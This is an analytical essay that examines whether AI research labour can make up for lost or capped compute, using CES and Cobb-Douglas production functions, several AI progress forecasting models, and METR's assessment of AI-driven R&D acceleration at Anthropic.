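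Davidson conceded that the history was compelling evidence against a CES function of labour and raw compute, and said that anyone using that function should choose a *ρ* above −0.2. He defended a version that replaces raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments. That number may have fallen slightly over the past decade, while labour has grown about tenfold after allowing for duplicated work and less selective hiring. If the two inputs were in balance a decade ago and *ρ* is −0.4, 1% more labour would now raise research effort by 0.28%, down from 0.5% then. Experiments would have become more of a bottleneck, but researchers would still be useful. Davidson thought this was roughly realistic.

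The numbers used in this defence also imply that unlimited labour could now raise research effort only 2.3-fold, but Davidson elsewhere calls any ceiling below tenfold implausible.

### What about prices?

Greenblatt added that if compute and researchers were strong complements, AI companies should have spent a shrinking share of their budgets on compute as chips got cheaper, but that share has grown. Whitfill replied that the relative price of compute had also changed enormously, so growth in compute per researcher proves little by itself. We have to compare the change in that ratio with the change in prices, as Whitfill and Wu tried to do.

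The reply answers only part of the objection. With an elasticity of 0.7, a thousandfold fall in the relative price of compute would lead companies to use about 126 times as much compute per researcher, but their spending on compute would fall eightfold relative to spending on researchers. Complementarity is therefore compatible with a large rise in compute per researcher, but not with a rise in compute's share of spending unless something else also changed. That other change could be the rise in the price of near-frontier experiments.

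### A cap on labour but not on compute

Greenblatt suggested that a different function might preserve a low ceiling on speed-ups from labour. More compute would always help, and labour would multiply the result by a factor with an upper limit that hardly depends on the amount of compute. He described this only in words, but a simple formula with the same property is

*R* = *K*^0.5 × [100*L*/(*L* + 99)]^0.5

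where *R* is research effort. At the starting point, with *K* and *L* both equal to 1, the two inputs matter almost equally. Unlimited labour can raise research effort at most tenfold. Yet a laboratory that lost 90% of its compute could make up for it with 11 times its labour, and one that lost 98% could do so with 99 times. Labour would fail only at a loss of 99%.

Under a CES function with the same tenfold ceiling, extra labour could not make up for even a 90% loss of compute. The mirror-image rule, which links the largest possible speed-up to the largest compute cut that labour can offset, assumes that doubling both inputs doubles research effort. In Greenblatt's alternative, this stops being true as labour becomes abundant. A forecaster who expects AI researchers to speed up progress only tenfold therefore need not believe that chip restrictions would be hard to work around.

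The alternative also implies that if labour and compute grow together, further labour eventually becomes worthless. Greenblatt found this somewhat crazy, but Davidson did not, because researchers might reach a point where they can't design better experiments or learn anything from smaller ones.

Davidson also sketched a formula in which progress per week is log(1000 + *L*^0.5 × *E*^0.5), where *L* is labour and *E* is the number of near-frontier experiments. Progress rises almost in proportion to effort at first, then ever more slowly, because some experiments must wait for others' results. A tenfold speed-up would be very hard to reach, but labour could still make up for any partial loss of experiments, since the two inputs combine as in a Cobb-Douglas function. Davidson didn't believe this formula either. Applied to other sciences, it would mean that expanding research eventually becomes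 pointless, which he says has never happened.

### Small measurements and large cuts

Economists often estimate *ρ* from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of about two, according to Forethought, while forecasts of AI research involve changes of a thousandfold or more. Economists also chose the CES form largely because it is mathematically convenient, and nobody has tested it over so wide a range.

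Such an extrapolation can fail badly. Suppose a laboratory has two kinds of project, coding and scaling, and completing either is equally valuable. A coding project takes nine units of labour and one of compute, while a scaling project takes one unit of labour and nine of compute. With 100 units of each input, the laboratory completes ten projects of each kind.

If it loses 40% of its compute, it can switch to 15 coding projects and five scaling projects, which takes 140 units of labour. If it loses 80%, it can do 20 coding projects with 180 units of labour. Up to this point, one extra unit of labour makes up for each lost unit of compute, so an economist would conclude that the inputs were perfect substitutes, with a *ρ* of 1. Beyond 80%, no amount of labour is enough, because even coding projects need some compute.

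The same problem came up in a debate about remote work. In a 2025 newsletter article for Epoch AI, Matthew Barnett (not the Barnett who catalogued AI innovations) asked what would happen if AI multiplied the remote workforce by 1,000. With an optimistic elasticity of about 10 between remote and in-person tasks, which he derived from the shift to working from home during the pandemic, output would rise about 300-fold. With a pessimistic elasticity of 0.5, it would rise between 1.5-fold and threefold.

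A critic replied with a model of two trades, accounting and bricklaying. Both need some remote and some in-person work, in nearly fixed proportions, but customers readily switch between the two trades. The overall elasticity starts near 10, as in Barnett's optimistic case. As remote work becomes abundant, the economy shifts towards accounting, until accounting's in-person work becomes the bottleneck and the elasticity drops below 1. In one version, output never exceeds 2.3 times its starting level. The critic also pointed out that the tasks that moved online in the pandemic were probably the easiest to move, so they are weak evidence about the rest.

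Economists have developed functions in which the elasticity changes with the mix of inputs. These could describe such a bottleneck, but they add another parameter that nobody has measured for AI research. Cunningham and colleagues decline to choose a function, saying it is "not obvious what this function looks like" when we understand so little about how AI and human researchers differ. Their approach needs only the effect of a small improvement in AI, but a laboratory facing a 90% cut in compute needs to know the effect of a large change.

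### Research as a set of tasks

Task-based models include bottlenecks explicitly. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, divide production into many tasks and write the output of task *i* as

*Y*(*i*) = *a*(*i*) × *K*(*i*) + *b*(*i*) × *L*(*i*)

where *K*(*i*) and *L*(*i*) are the capital and labour assigned to the task, and *a*(*i*) and *b*(*i*) are their productivities. Within a task, machines and people are perfect substitutes, so firms use whichever is cheaper. A CES function with an elasticity below 1 then combines the tasks, which makes them "weak links": unlimited output of some tasks can't make up for a shortage in the others.

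This separates two effects of cheaper machines that a single elasticity combines: firms use more machines in tasks that are already automated, and they automate more tasks. The elasticity between capital and labour therefore differs from the elasticity between tasks. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had automated no more tasks after 1950, they would have had essentially no productivity growth since then, even with machines improving as fast as they did. They call their numbers very preliminary, partly because they relied on ChatGPT to estimate how many tasks firms had automated.

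A laboratory short of chips wants instead to move tasks from chips to researchers. Suppose half of its research tasks need chips and the elasticity between tasks is 0.71 (*ρ* = −0.4). If researchers can never take over those tasks, extra researchers can make up for lost compute only while more than 18% of the original compute remains. If researchers find ways to do half of those tasks without chips, perhaps by predicting results they used to test, the threshold falls to 1.6%. Finding ways to do some of these tasks without chips could therefore matter more than the exact elasticity.

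Tadepalli uses the same framework to study how AI systems take over research tasks from people. If the elasticity between tasks is 0.61 and AI can do half of them, unlimited AI labour could raise research effort to at most 5.9 times what people achieve alone. The limit rises to about 370 times if AI can do 90% of the tasks.

In this model, a software intelligence explosion requires both the cost of running AI and the human-only share of tasks to fall quickly enough. Tadepalli compares each rate of decline with the growth of research inputs, and a ratio above 1 is quick enough. For running costs, the central ratio is 1.07. For the human-only share, Tadepalli uses data from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, based on how long the tasks take a skilled person. If the lengths of research tasks follow the same pattern as METR's test tasks, each doubling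 of the length AI can complete automates about 60% of the remaining human work, and the ratio is 3.45.

Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with uncertain inputs. Both ratios exceeded 1 in 49% of them, which is the figure given earlier for an explosion. In another 37%, AI took over tasks quickly enough, but its running costs did not fall quickly enough. Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs. The model also leaves out research compute. If some tasks need it, an explosion would presumably also require those tasks to become less important or experiments to become cheaper.

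### Substitution takes time

Economists often find that capital and labour are complements over a few years, yet a Cobb-Douglas function describes long-run growth fairly well. Jones (2003), in *Growth, Capital Shares, and a New Perspective on Production Functions*, explains how both could be true. A production technique suits a particular mix of inputs and works badly with a very different one. In the long run, people discover techniques that suit the new mix. Jones writes output as

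*Y* = [*α* × (*K*/*K*\*)^*ρ* + (1 − *α*) × (*L*/*L*\*)^*ρ*]^(1/*ρ*) × *K*\*^*α* × (*A*\* × *L*\*)^(1 − *α*)

where *K*\* and *L*\* are the amounts of capital and labour that suit the current technique and *A*\* is its productivity. The part in square brackets is a CES function with a negative *ρ*, and it describes what happens before the technique changes. Once a firm finds a technique that fits its new inputs, that part equals 1 and only the Cobb-Douglas part remains.

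For example, suppose a laboratory loses 90% of its chips and increases its number of researchers tenfold, with an *α* of 0.5 and a short-run *ρ* of −0.4. At first, its research effort falls to 39% of the old level. If it later finds methods that suit its new mix of chips and researchers as well as the old methods suited the old mix, its research effort returns to 100%.

The long-run result depends on which techniques are available to discover. In Jones's model, each new technique has two random productivities, one for capital and one for labour, drawn from Pareto distributions. In a Pareto distribution, doubling the productivity always makes a technique rarer by the same factor. The best techniques at each mix of inputs then trace out a Cobb-Douglas function. Jones later developed this result further in *The Shape of Production Functions and the Direction of Technical Change*. Other economists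 have shown that if the two productivities are related, the long-run function can be CES instead. So a long-run *ρ* of zero is a plausible assumption for AI research, but it doesn't necessarily hold.

Forethought suggests that fast-thinking AI researchers could adapt in days or weeks to a sudden abundance of labour, where people might take years or decades. This is plausible for reorganising teams or rewriting code. But a laboratory also has to test whether its new methods work, and thinking faster doesn't make a training run finish sooner. A laboratory that has just lost most of its chips would be looking for methods that need fewer experiments while able to run only a few, so adapting could take much longer than a few weeks.

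The success Greenblatt cites in the historical argument is evidence about long-run substitution, because the field had 13 years to adjust to abundant compute. The effects of a sudden export ban would initially depend on short-run substitution.

### Smarter and faster researchers

The factory estimates leave out gains from smarter or faster researchers, which could be large. In a survey cited by Forethought, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher were as good as a company's best employee, rather than its median one. Their median guess was a sixfold speedup. If *α* is 0.5 and *ρ* is −0.4, that speedup is impossible at fixed compute, because even unlimited labour could speed up research only 5.7-fold. If *ρ* is instead −0.2, a sixfold speedup would take about 100 times as many ordinary researchers.

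Treating talent as extra labour can mislead forecasters. Tadepalli notes that standard models imply that enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Talent may act more like extra compute. If better researchers choose experiments that are twice as informative, the laboratory gains as much as it would from doubling its chips. Greater skill could then overcome a limit that no number of average researchers could overcome.

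In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland ask readers to compare three imaginary companies that use the same total compute.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Median at a leading AI company | Typical mix at a fast-growing AI company | Level of the world's 100 best |
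| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

AutomatedCorp is an imagined company whose AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people. Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match SlowCorp's progress. If having fewer, slower researchers would reduce progress that much, he argues, having more, faster ones should increase it by a similar factor. His best guess is that AutomatedCorp would make about 20 times as much progress as NormalCorp. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, reason similarly that progress would slow dramatically with a tenth as many researchers, or with researchers a tenth as fast, so a larger workforce could speed it up substantially.

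But losing labour can hurt much more than gaining it helps, as a negative *ρ* implies. With an *α* of 0.5 and a *ρ* of −0.4, a tenfold cut in labour reduces a laboratory's research effort about fourfold, to 24% of its original level, while a tenfold increase multiplies it by only 2.4. Greenblatt and Lifland compare this to growing wheat. A farmer with a hundredth of the usual water would harvest far less, but a hundred times the water would hardly help.

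The CES function shows how much this matters for the three companies. Leaving quality aside and using Greenblatt's allowances for duplicated work, SlowCorp has about 1/160 of NormalCorp's labour and AutomatedCorp has about 160 times as much. If *ρ* is zero, SlowCorp has about 1/13 of NormalCorp's research effort and AutomatedCorp has about 13 times as much. If *ρ* is −0.4, SlowCorp has just over 1/40 of NormalCorp's research effort, but AutomatedCorp has only about four times as much. Someone who agrees that SlowCorp would be terrible could therefore still doubt that AutomatedCorp would be very fast.

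Greenblatt doubts this asymmetry, again because compute has changed so much in the past without either input becoming useless. He also imagines aliens who have our chips but think 50 times as slowly as we do. They could worry, wrongly, that faster researchers wouldn't help them much. Davidson answered that, unlike real researchers, those aliens would never complain about a shortage of compute. Still, he thought they could use extra compute, for example to search automatically through many designs, and he called this probably the strongest argument against the near-frontier version of the CES function.

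Another reader objected that SlowCorp would have 625,000 chips per researcher but use methods designed for a very different ratio. If AI research had always been short of labour, companies would have automated more of their experiments and learned to train models in a day. Such a SlowCorp would do much better than one created overnight. This is Jones's distinction between the short and long run, so imagining a sudden loss of labour overstates the lasting damage. AutomatedCorp would have 50 years of thinking time to adapt, so the objection is a weaker reason to lower the estimate of its speed.

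### When one route needs few chips

Forethought also objects that the CES function treats research as if every part had to succeed, when there may be several routes to better AI. Researchers might extrapolate from small experiments, build better software around existing models, or have AI systems generate their own training data. If one of these routes needs little compute, a lab short of compute can concentrate on it.

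A research method that is too inefficient to use today might become the best one if AI labour becomes plentiful. Suppose the usual method has an *α* of 0.5 and a *ρ* of −0.4, and another method needs no chips but gets only 1% as much research effort from the same staff. A laboratory with 100 times the labour could use the second method to restore its old research effort after losing all its chips, which would be impossible with the usual method.

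A laboratory can switch to work that needs few chips, but if that work yields only limited gains, the laboratory will eventually have to return to the experiments it lacks the compute to run. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help with some kinds of algorithm much more than others, which could cause temporary "growth spurts". Suppose a job has two necessary steps that each use half the compute. Even if AI cuts the compute for one step to almost nothing, the whole job becomes only about twice as efficient. Code that already runs at 50% of the hardware's maximum speed can likewise improve only twofold.

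### Davidson's range for *ρ*

Davidson's preferred range for *ρ*, between −0.2 and 0, is a judgement based on several of these arguments. Long-run substitution and the possibility of alternative routes support a value near zero, and Greenblatt's historical argument later made Davidson more confident that *ρ* for raw compute is above −0.2. He still thinks zero is probably a little too high. Allowing for compute bottlenecks, he puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 10–40%. He defines this as software gains equivalent to having at least 100,000 times as much training compute, achieved within a year and without new hardware.

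The lower end rests mostly on his view that unlimited labour could probably speed up research at least 30-fold. He reached this view by talking to AI researchers and thinking through what abundant labour could do. He is more confident that unlimited labour could speed up research more than tenfold, but that requires only a *ρ* above about −0.3.

Those two judgements imply very different labour requirements for a laboratory that loses 90% of its compute. With an *α* of 0.5, it would need 81 times its labour to maintain its output if *ρ* is −0.2, but more than 50 million times if *ρ* is −0.3.

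## How much would a compute cut slow research in forecasting models?

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, introduced the AI Futures Model in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) to predict when AI systems will automate AI research and how fast progress will then be. The model's median *ρ* is about −0.155, inside Davidson's preferred range. The model also has values for every other quantity the calculation needs, so we can work out what it implies for a laboratory that loses 90% of its compute.

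### Coders, chips and research taste

The model splits research labour into two parts. Coding labour builds and runs experiments. Research taste is the skill of choosing which experiments to run and learning from the results. Coding labour and experiment compute combine into experiment throughput, *X*:

*X* = [*α* × *K*^(0.65*ρ*) + (1 − *α*) × *L*^(0.5*ρ*)]^(1/*ρ*)

Research effort, which is *X* multiplied by research taste, drives software progress through a Jones-style law. The exponents 0.65 and 0.5 account for the difficulty of doing more things at once. Because of the 0.5, having 100 times as many coders speeds up work only as much as making the original coders ten times faster.

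The developers set the main values by interviewing and polling AI researchers, who had to imagine having ten times the compute, or unlimited coders. They settled on a 2.5-fold gain in research effort from ten times the experiment compute, and roughly a doubling from a hundred times the human coding labour. They estimated that unlimited coding labour could raise research effort about 15-fold at most, with a 90% range from 2 to about 200. A compute weight of 0.66 reproduces all three central figures almost exactly.

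The group's earlier model had no separate input for experiment compute. For that model, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) guessed in *Takeoff Forecast* that coding about 100 times as fast would make research five times as fast, because researchers would still have to wait for experiments and decide what to try next. Adding experiment compute pushed back the forecast date for a superhuman coder by about a year.

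The 15-fold cap applies only to coding. Doubling research taste doubles research effort, however few chips the laboratory has. With the values above, a laboratory that loses 90% of its experiment compute and hires nobody keeps about 36% of its research effort. A 2.8-fold improvement in research taste would restore the rest. The model sets the taste of the best researcher in a thousand at 3.7 times the median, so AI systems with excellent research taste could make up for the lost compute even though adding many ordinary coders could not.

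Lifland expects progress after automation to be somewhat faster than the model predicts, partly because the model leaves out the option of switching to research that needs fewer experiments.

### How many researchers replace nine-tenths of the compute?

Greenblatt uses a simpler function in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a 2026 post prompted by a survey of Anthropic's staff. The speed of AI research is proportional to

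(staff speed)^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45

The exponents add up to 1 because a laboratory whose staff and experiments both ran twice as fast would do the same work in half the time. Greenblatt is unsure of the exact values and finds 0.7 and 0.3 somewhat plausible in either order. He trusts the function only for changes of less than about 30-fold.

Thomas Kwa's simple model in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) is also Cobb-Douglas, but labour's exponent makes up only 12% to 35% of the total. Kwa describes the input values as educated guesses, drawn from other models and from asking around.

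The next table applies the earlier formula for compensating labour to these exponents. The results are our own arithmetic, not figures the forecasters published. The table uses the AI Futures Model's square-root rule throughout to compare staff speed with headcount.

| Model | Research effort left with no hiring | Staff speed needed | Headcount needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, labour exponent 0.7 | 50% | 2.7 | 7.2 |
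| Greenblatt, labour exponent 0.55 | 35% | 6.6 | 43 |
| Greenblatt, labour exponent 0.3 | 20% | 215 | 46,000 |
| AI Futures, if 100 times the labour triples effort | 40% | 6.8 | 47 |
| AI Futures, if 100 times the labour doubles effort | 40% | 21 | 440 |
| AI Futures, full formula | 36% | 88 | 7,800 |
| Kwa | 13–30% | 8.5–4,600 | 72–22 million |

Greenblatt's central estimate of 6.6 looks far more optimistic than the AI Futures range of 47 to 440 mostly because the two measure labour differently. Greenblatt's figure means that every employee does everything, including thinking and meetings, 6.6 times as fast. The AI Futures figures refer to hiring more people, who get in one another's way. Under the square-root rule, 6.6 times the speed is equivalent to 43 times the headcount.

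The rest of the gap depends on which work the extra people do. The doubling of research effort covers only coders. One of the AI Futures model's developers suggested raising it to a tripling to allow for people who do other research work, which lowers that model's figure to 47, almost the same as Greenblatt's 43. So the two models agree fairly well when they cover the same kind of labour, and the uncertainty about Greenblatt's exponents matters much more than the difference between them. At a labour exponent of 0.3, the answer also lies far outside the 30-fold range in which he trusts the function.

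Constant exponents make labour look more useful than it is in the full AI Futures formula. With constant exponents, each 1% of extra staff adds the same percentage to research effort, however scarce compute becomes. In the full formula, 1% more coders adds about 0.17% at first, but only about 0.09% after a tenfold compute cut and enough hiring to make up for it. With 440 times as many coders, the laboratory would be back to only 76% of its old research effort. Full recovery would take about 7,800 times as many coders.

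Even that figure depends on the uncertain 15-fold cap. If unlimited coders could raise research effort less than about 4.5-fold at full compute, and the other exponents stayed the same, no number of coders could make up for a tenfold cut in compute. The developers' 90% range includes caps that low.

Kwa asked Lifland why the AI Futures Model doesn't simply use a Cobb-Douglas function, since its plausible range for *ρ* includes zero. As Kwa recalls, Lifland answered roughly that a fixed staff with infinite compute would then make infinitely fast progress, which seemed implausible. Kwa finds this less implausible, and adds that the choice hardly affects his forecast because the ratio of labour to compute changes only 10- to 100-fold over the period. That is a fair defence of a forecast in which both inputs grow, but it doesn't apply to a compute cut, which would change the ratio by a factor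 of thousands.

### Cutting training as well as experiments

In 2026, one of the AI Futures Model's developers used a modified version of the model to estimate what would happen if a company lost 90% of its research and development compute. The cut applies equally to experiments, AI researchers and final training runs. In the median simulation, AI progress becomes about six times slower, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8, than at a company whose labour and compute stop growing when the cut happens but are not reduced. The slowdown would be larger relative to a company that kept adding chips.

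The modification changes how training adds up. Many models calculate a company's capability by multiplying all the training compute it has ever used by the current quality of its software, which gives odd results after a compute cut. If the modeller reduces the accumulated training tenfold, the company's best AI system instantly gets worse in the model, even though the company still has the original system. If the modeller leaves the accumulated training alone, every new algorithm improves training runs that finished years ago, and the cut slows progress only about twofold or less.

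The modified model treats training as a flow:

rate of increase in *C* = *T* × *A*

Here *C* is capability, *T* is training compute used per year and *A* is the level of the software. A better algorithm makes future training more valuable, but not past training. On the day of the cut, *T* falls tenfold and so does the growth rate of capability, *TA*/*C*. The rate then partly recovers, because software is now growing faster than capability. It levels off when the two are growing at the same rate.

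We can find the eventual slowdown by comparing a company that suffered the cut with one that did not, at the moment each reaches the same capability. If the first company is progressing *N* times as slowly with a tenth of the training compute, its software must be 10/*N* times as good. It has therefore used up more of the easy ideas, which slows its software progress by a further factor of (10/*N*)^*β*. If the loss of research effort alone slows software progress by a factor of *q*,

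*N* = *q* × (10/*N*)^*β*

which gives

*N* = (*q* × 10^*β*)^(1/(1 + *β*))

For example, with a *q* of 2.5 and a *β* of 1.7, *N* is about 6. When *β* is close to zero, the slowdown is about *q*. When *β* is very large, software is almost impossible to improve, and the slowdown approaches the full factor of 10.

Extra researchers can't do much about this. In the same example, if the company hired enough people to restore its research effort, *q* would be 1, but progress would still be 4.3 times slower because the company would still be training its models with a tenth of the compute. To avoid any slowdown, its software would have to be ten times as good at every level of capability, which would take 50 times its original research effort. With a tenth of the compute, unlimited coders could provide only about 3.4 times the original effort under the 15-fold cap, which would leave progress 2.7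 times slower.

Labour helps even less in the simulations. In many of them, the cut starts when AI systems have already automated most coding, so research effort is close to its ceiling and depends almost entirely on experiment compute. For the same reason, also losing 90% of the AI researchers adds little to the slowdown. If the cut comes two years before full automation of coding, when labour matters more, the median slowdown falls to about fivefold.

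The forecasting model treats training as one continuous run, which probably makes its estimated slowdown too small. A company sometimes has to train a new AI model from scratch, perhaps because a better design won't work with the old one, and getting back to the same capability would take much longer with a tenth of the chips. The main uncertainties are how fast software is improving now and how much research effort depends on experiment compute, for which the forecasting model again relies on the poll.

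The AI Futures Project has since added this change to its main model. Companies in the model now have to train a system before they benefit from better algorithms, which makes very fast progress less likely even without a compute cut.

### If chips merely stop increasing

A government might find it easier to stop a company from adding chips than to take chips away. A developer of the AI Futures Model used Kokotajlo's then-current settings to estimate the effect of halting all growth in experiment and training compute.

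| Start of halt | Automated coding arrives | Time from halt to automated coding | Time from automated coding to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No halt | 2030 | – | 1.3 years |
| January 2027 | 2039 | 12 years instead of 3 | Well over 5 years |
| January 2029 | March 2031 | 2.2 years instead of 1.2 | 4 years |

The AI Futures Project has since moved its forecasts somewhat earlier, so the dates are less useful than the comparison between them. Halting growth in 2027 quadruples the time until automated coding, while halting it in 2029 less than doubles it.

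The timing of a halt matters because the company keeps all its chips and loses only those it would have added later. After a 2027 halt, those missing chips would have made a growing difference over many years. By 2029, the company has had two more years to accumulate chips and has little work left before coding is automated.

The developer also gave a simplified explanation of the fourfold figure. Without a halt, experiment compute would grow two- to threefold a year and human labour 1.5- to twofold. Given the model's estimates of how much each contributes, compute would supply about 70% of the growth in research effort. If compute stopped growing, the growth rate of software would therefore eventually fall to about 30% of normal. The fall would be gradual, so software progress would average about half its normal pace over the first 12 years. Training compute would also stop growing, which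 would roughly halve total progress again, to about a quarter of its normal pace.

The missing compute would have raised the company's research effort by a factor of about 1.4 each year. If a hundred times the labour triples research effort, making up for that loss by hiring would mean multiplying staff by an extra factor of about 4 every year, on top of planned hiring. If a hundred times the labour only doubles effort, the extra factor is about 9. No company could hire that fast for long, and even one that did would still lack the extra training compute.

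### A forecast in which only compute matters

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), Whitfill, Snodin and Becker assume that experiment compute is the only input to better algorithms, so it replaces research effort in the Jones-style law. In the model, adding researchers therefore cannot make up for lost compute. They chose this assumption because it is plausible and simplifies the calculation, and they state that it rules out a software intelligence explosion.

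If compute grows at a steady rate, algorithmic progress eventually settles at a steady rate too, because ideas get harder to find. That rate is *λ*/*β* times the growth rate of experiment compute, so halving compute growth eventually halves the rate of algorithmic progress. Growth in training compute also halves if the company keeps dividing its chips in the same way.

The forecast is for METR's time horizon, a measure of the length of software tasks that AI systems can complete. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon for a 50% success rate doubled about every seven months, while OpenAI's research and development compute also grew at a roughly constant rate. Whitfill and colleagues infer that the horizon rises as a fixed power of effective training compute, which is compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. In this model, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the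 time horizon.

They tested part of this on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Models in each family use the same algorithms but different amounts of training compute. On logarithmic scales, a single slope explained 91% of the variation in time horizon within the groups they compared, and 95% after they allowed for models that had too little or too much data for their size. This supports the link between training compute and capability, but it doesn't test whether algorithmic progress depends on experiment compute alone. The historical trends can't show that either, because company staff also grew over those years.

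OpenAI's spending projections imply that its compute will keep growing quickly until about 2028 and then more slowly. On that path, an AI system that completes month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and one that completes them 80% of the time arrives seven years later than on the old trend. The delay is longer for harder milestones because more of the progress towards them has to happen after compute growth slows. If each increase in compute also brings a smaller proportional gain than the last, as the model families weakly suggest, even a system that completes week-long tasks half the time could arrive seven years late instead of two.

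An appendix to the paper adds labour to the forecast with a Cobb-Douglas function. It uses an earlier estimate for OpenAI, which gives labour an exponent of 0.67 and compute 0.33. These exponents favour labour more than Greenblatt's central guess does. Halving compute growth then reduces the growth of time horizons by about 45%, compared with 50% without labour. Whitfill and colleagues reasonably conclude that adding labour hardly changes their forecast.

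But that result assumes that staff keep growing 1.6-fold a year, as OpenAI's did, so it doesn't show that extra staff would be useless. With the appendix's exponents, a laboratory could make up for a tenfold cut in experiment compute with only 3.1 times its labour, the second-lowest figure among these models. If compute growth slowed from fourfold to twofold a year, staff would have to grow about 2.2-fold a year to keep algorithms improving at the old rate, and about 6.7-fold to keep time horizons on trend as well. The second figure is higher because algorithms would have to improve faster than before to make up for smaller training runs.

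Later data have weakened the assumption of a steady trend in time horizons. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, including METR's 50% time horizon, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. *METR Time Horizons* puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, which is about twice as fast as the trend Whitfill and colleagues used. If growth in total compute has not sped up to match, capability depends less tightly on compute than in their model.

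However, the acceleration may have come from compute. Companies rapidly increased their spending on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. *METR Time Horizons* points out that they probably can't keep this up for much more than another year. Growth would then depend again on total compute, which increases more slowly, though any milestones reached before the slowdown wouldn't be delayed. Any slowdown will be hard to detect with the same measure because, according to Greenblatt's *My picture of the present in AI*, METR's older set of tasks has become too easy to measure the 50% horizon of the best systems.

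### The assumption behind each answer

Most of these results depend heavily on one assumption. The last column of the table gives our own estimate of how much the result would change under a different assumption, except in the row for the cut to all compute, where the alternative comes from the analysis itself.

| Model and question | Answer | Assumption that drives it | Answer if it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
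| Greenblatt: replacing 90% of experiment compute | 6.6 times the staff speed | Labour's exponent stays at 0.55 however scarce compute is | 215 times if the exponent is 0.3 |
| AI Futures Model: the same | 7,800 times the coders | Unlimited coders can raise research effort 15-fold | Impossible if the cap is below about 4.5 |
| Kwa: the same | 72 to 22 million times the labour | Labour has 12–35% of the total exponent | 10 times if labour has half |
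| Modified AI Futures Model: losing 90% of all compute | Progress 6 times slower | New algorithms improve only later training | About twice as slow, or less, if they also improve past training |
| AI Futures Model: no compute growth from 2027 | Progress 4 times slower | Compute supplies about 70% of the growth in research effort | About twice as slow if labour supplies all of it |
| Whitfill and colleagues: replacing 90% of experiment compute | Impossible | Only compute produces better algorithms | 3.1 times the labour if its exponent is 0.67 |

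## What do the AI companies' research records show?

The forecasting models rely on guesses about how much adding labour helps when compute is limited. AI systems have recently added a lot of labour at the leading companies, so the companies' records might show whether those guesses are right.

METR had unusual access to Anthropic. Its staff spent 11 weeks there between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks.

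The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others. The METR team was not unanimous, and it said it would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3.

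METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but it thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. One employee thought hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share.

Outsiders can't check how METR reached the 80% figure. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it redacted what METR calls "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The redactions covered estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. Partway through, it also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety.

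METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. METR's finding is also little evidence of how well extra researchers could make up for the loss of most of a company's chips, because a company that can buy more chips whenever its experiments start to queue may never hit a compute bottleneck, whatever its *ρ*.

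### How much labour does it take to double progress?

Researchers have to become much more than twice as productive to double the pace of AI progress. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that capability depends on both training compute and algorithms. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, widens this range to 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.

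Labour is also only one input to better algorithms. In a Cobb-Douglas function with equal weights, if research compute grows no faster than before, labour has to increase by the square of the desired speed-up, so a two- to threefold speed-up takes 4 to 9 times the labour. Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so Cotra estimates that sustaining the new pace now takes roughly ten times the labour.

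This is close to what Anthropic's staff reported in informal polls. On average, they said the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. The polls also can't confirm the Cobb-Douglas function, because other values of *ρ* give similar answers. The next table shows how much labour has to grow for a given increase in research effort, with an *α* of 0.5 and before allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

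| Increase in research effort | *ρ* = 0.61 | *ρ* = 0 | *ρ* = −0.4 | Any *ρ*, if research compute grows as fast as labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3.3 | 4 | 5.2 | 2 |
| 2.5-fold | 4.5 | 6.3 | 11 | 2.5 |
| 3-fold | 5.8 | 9 | 22 | 3 |

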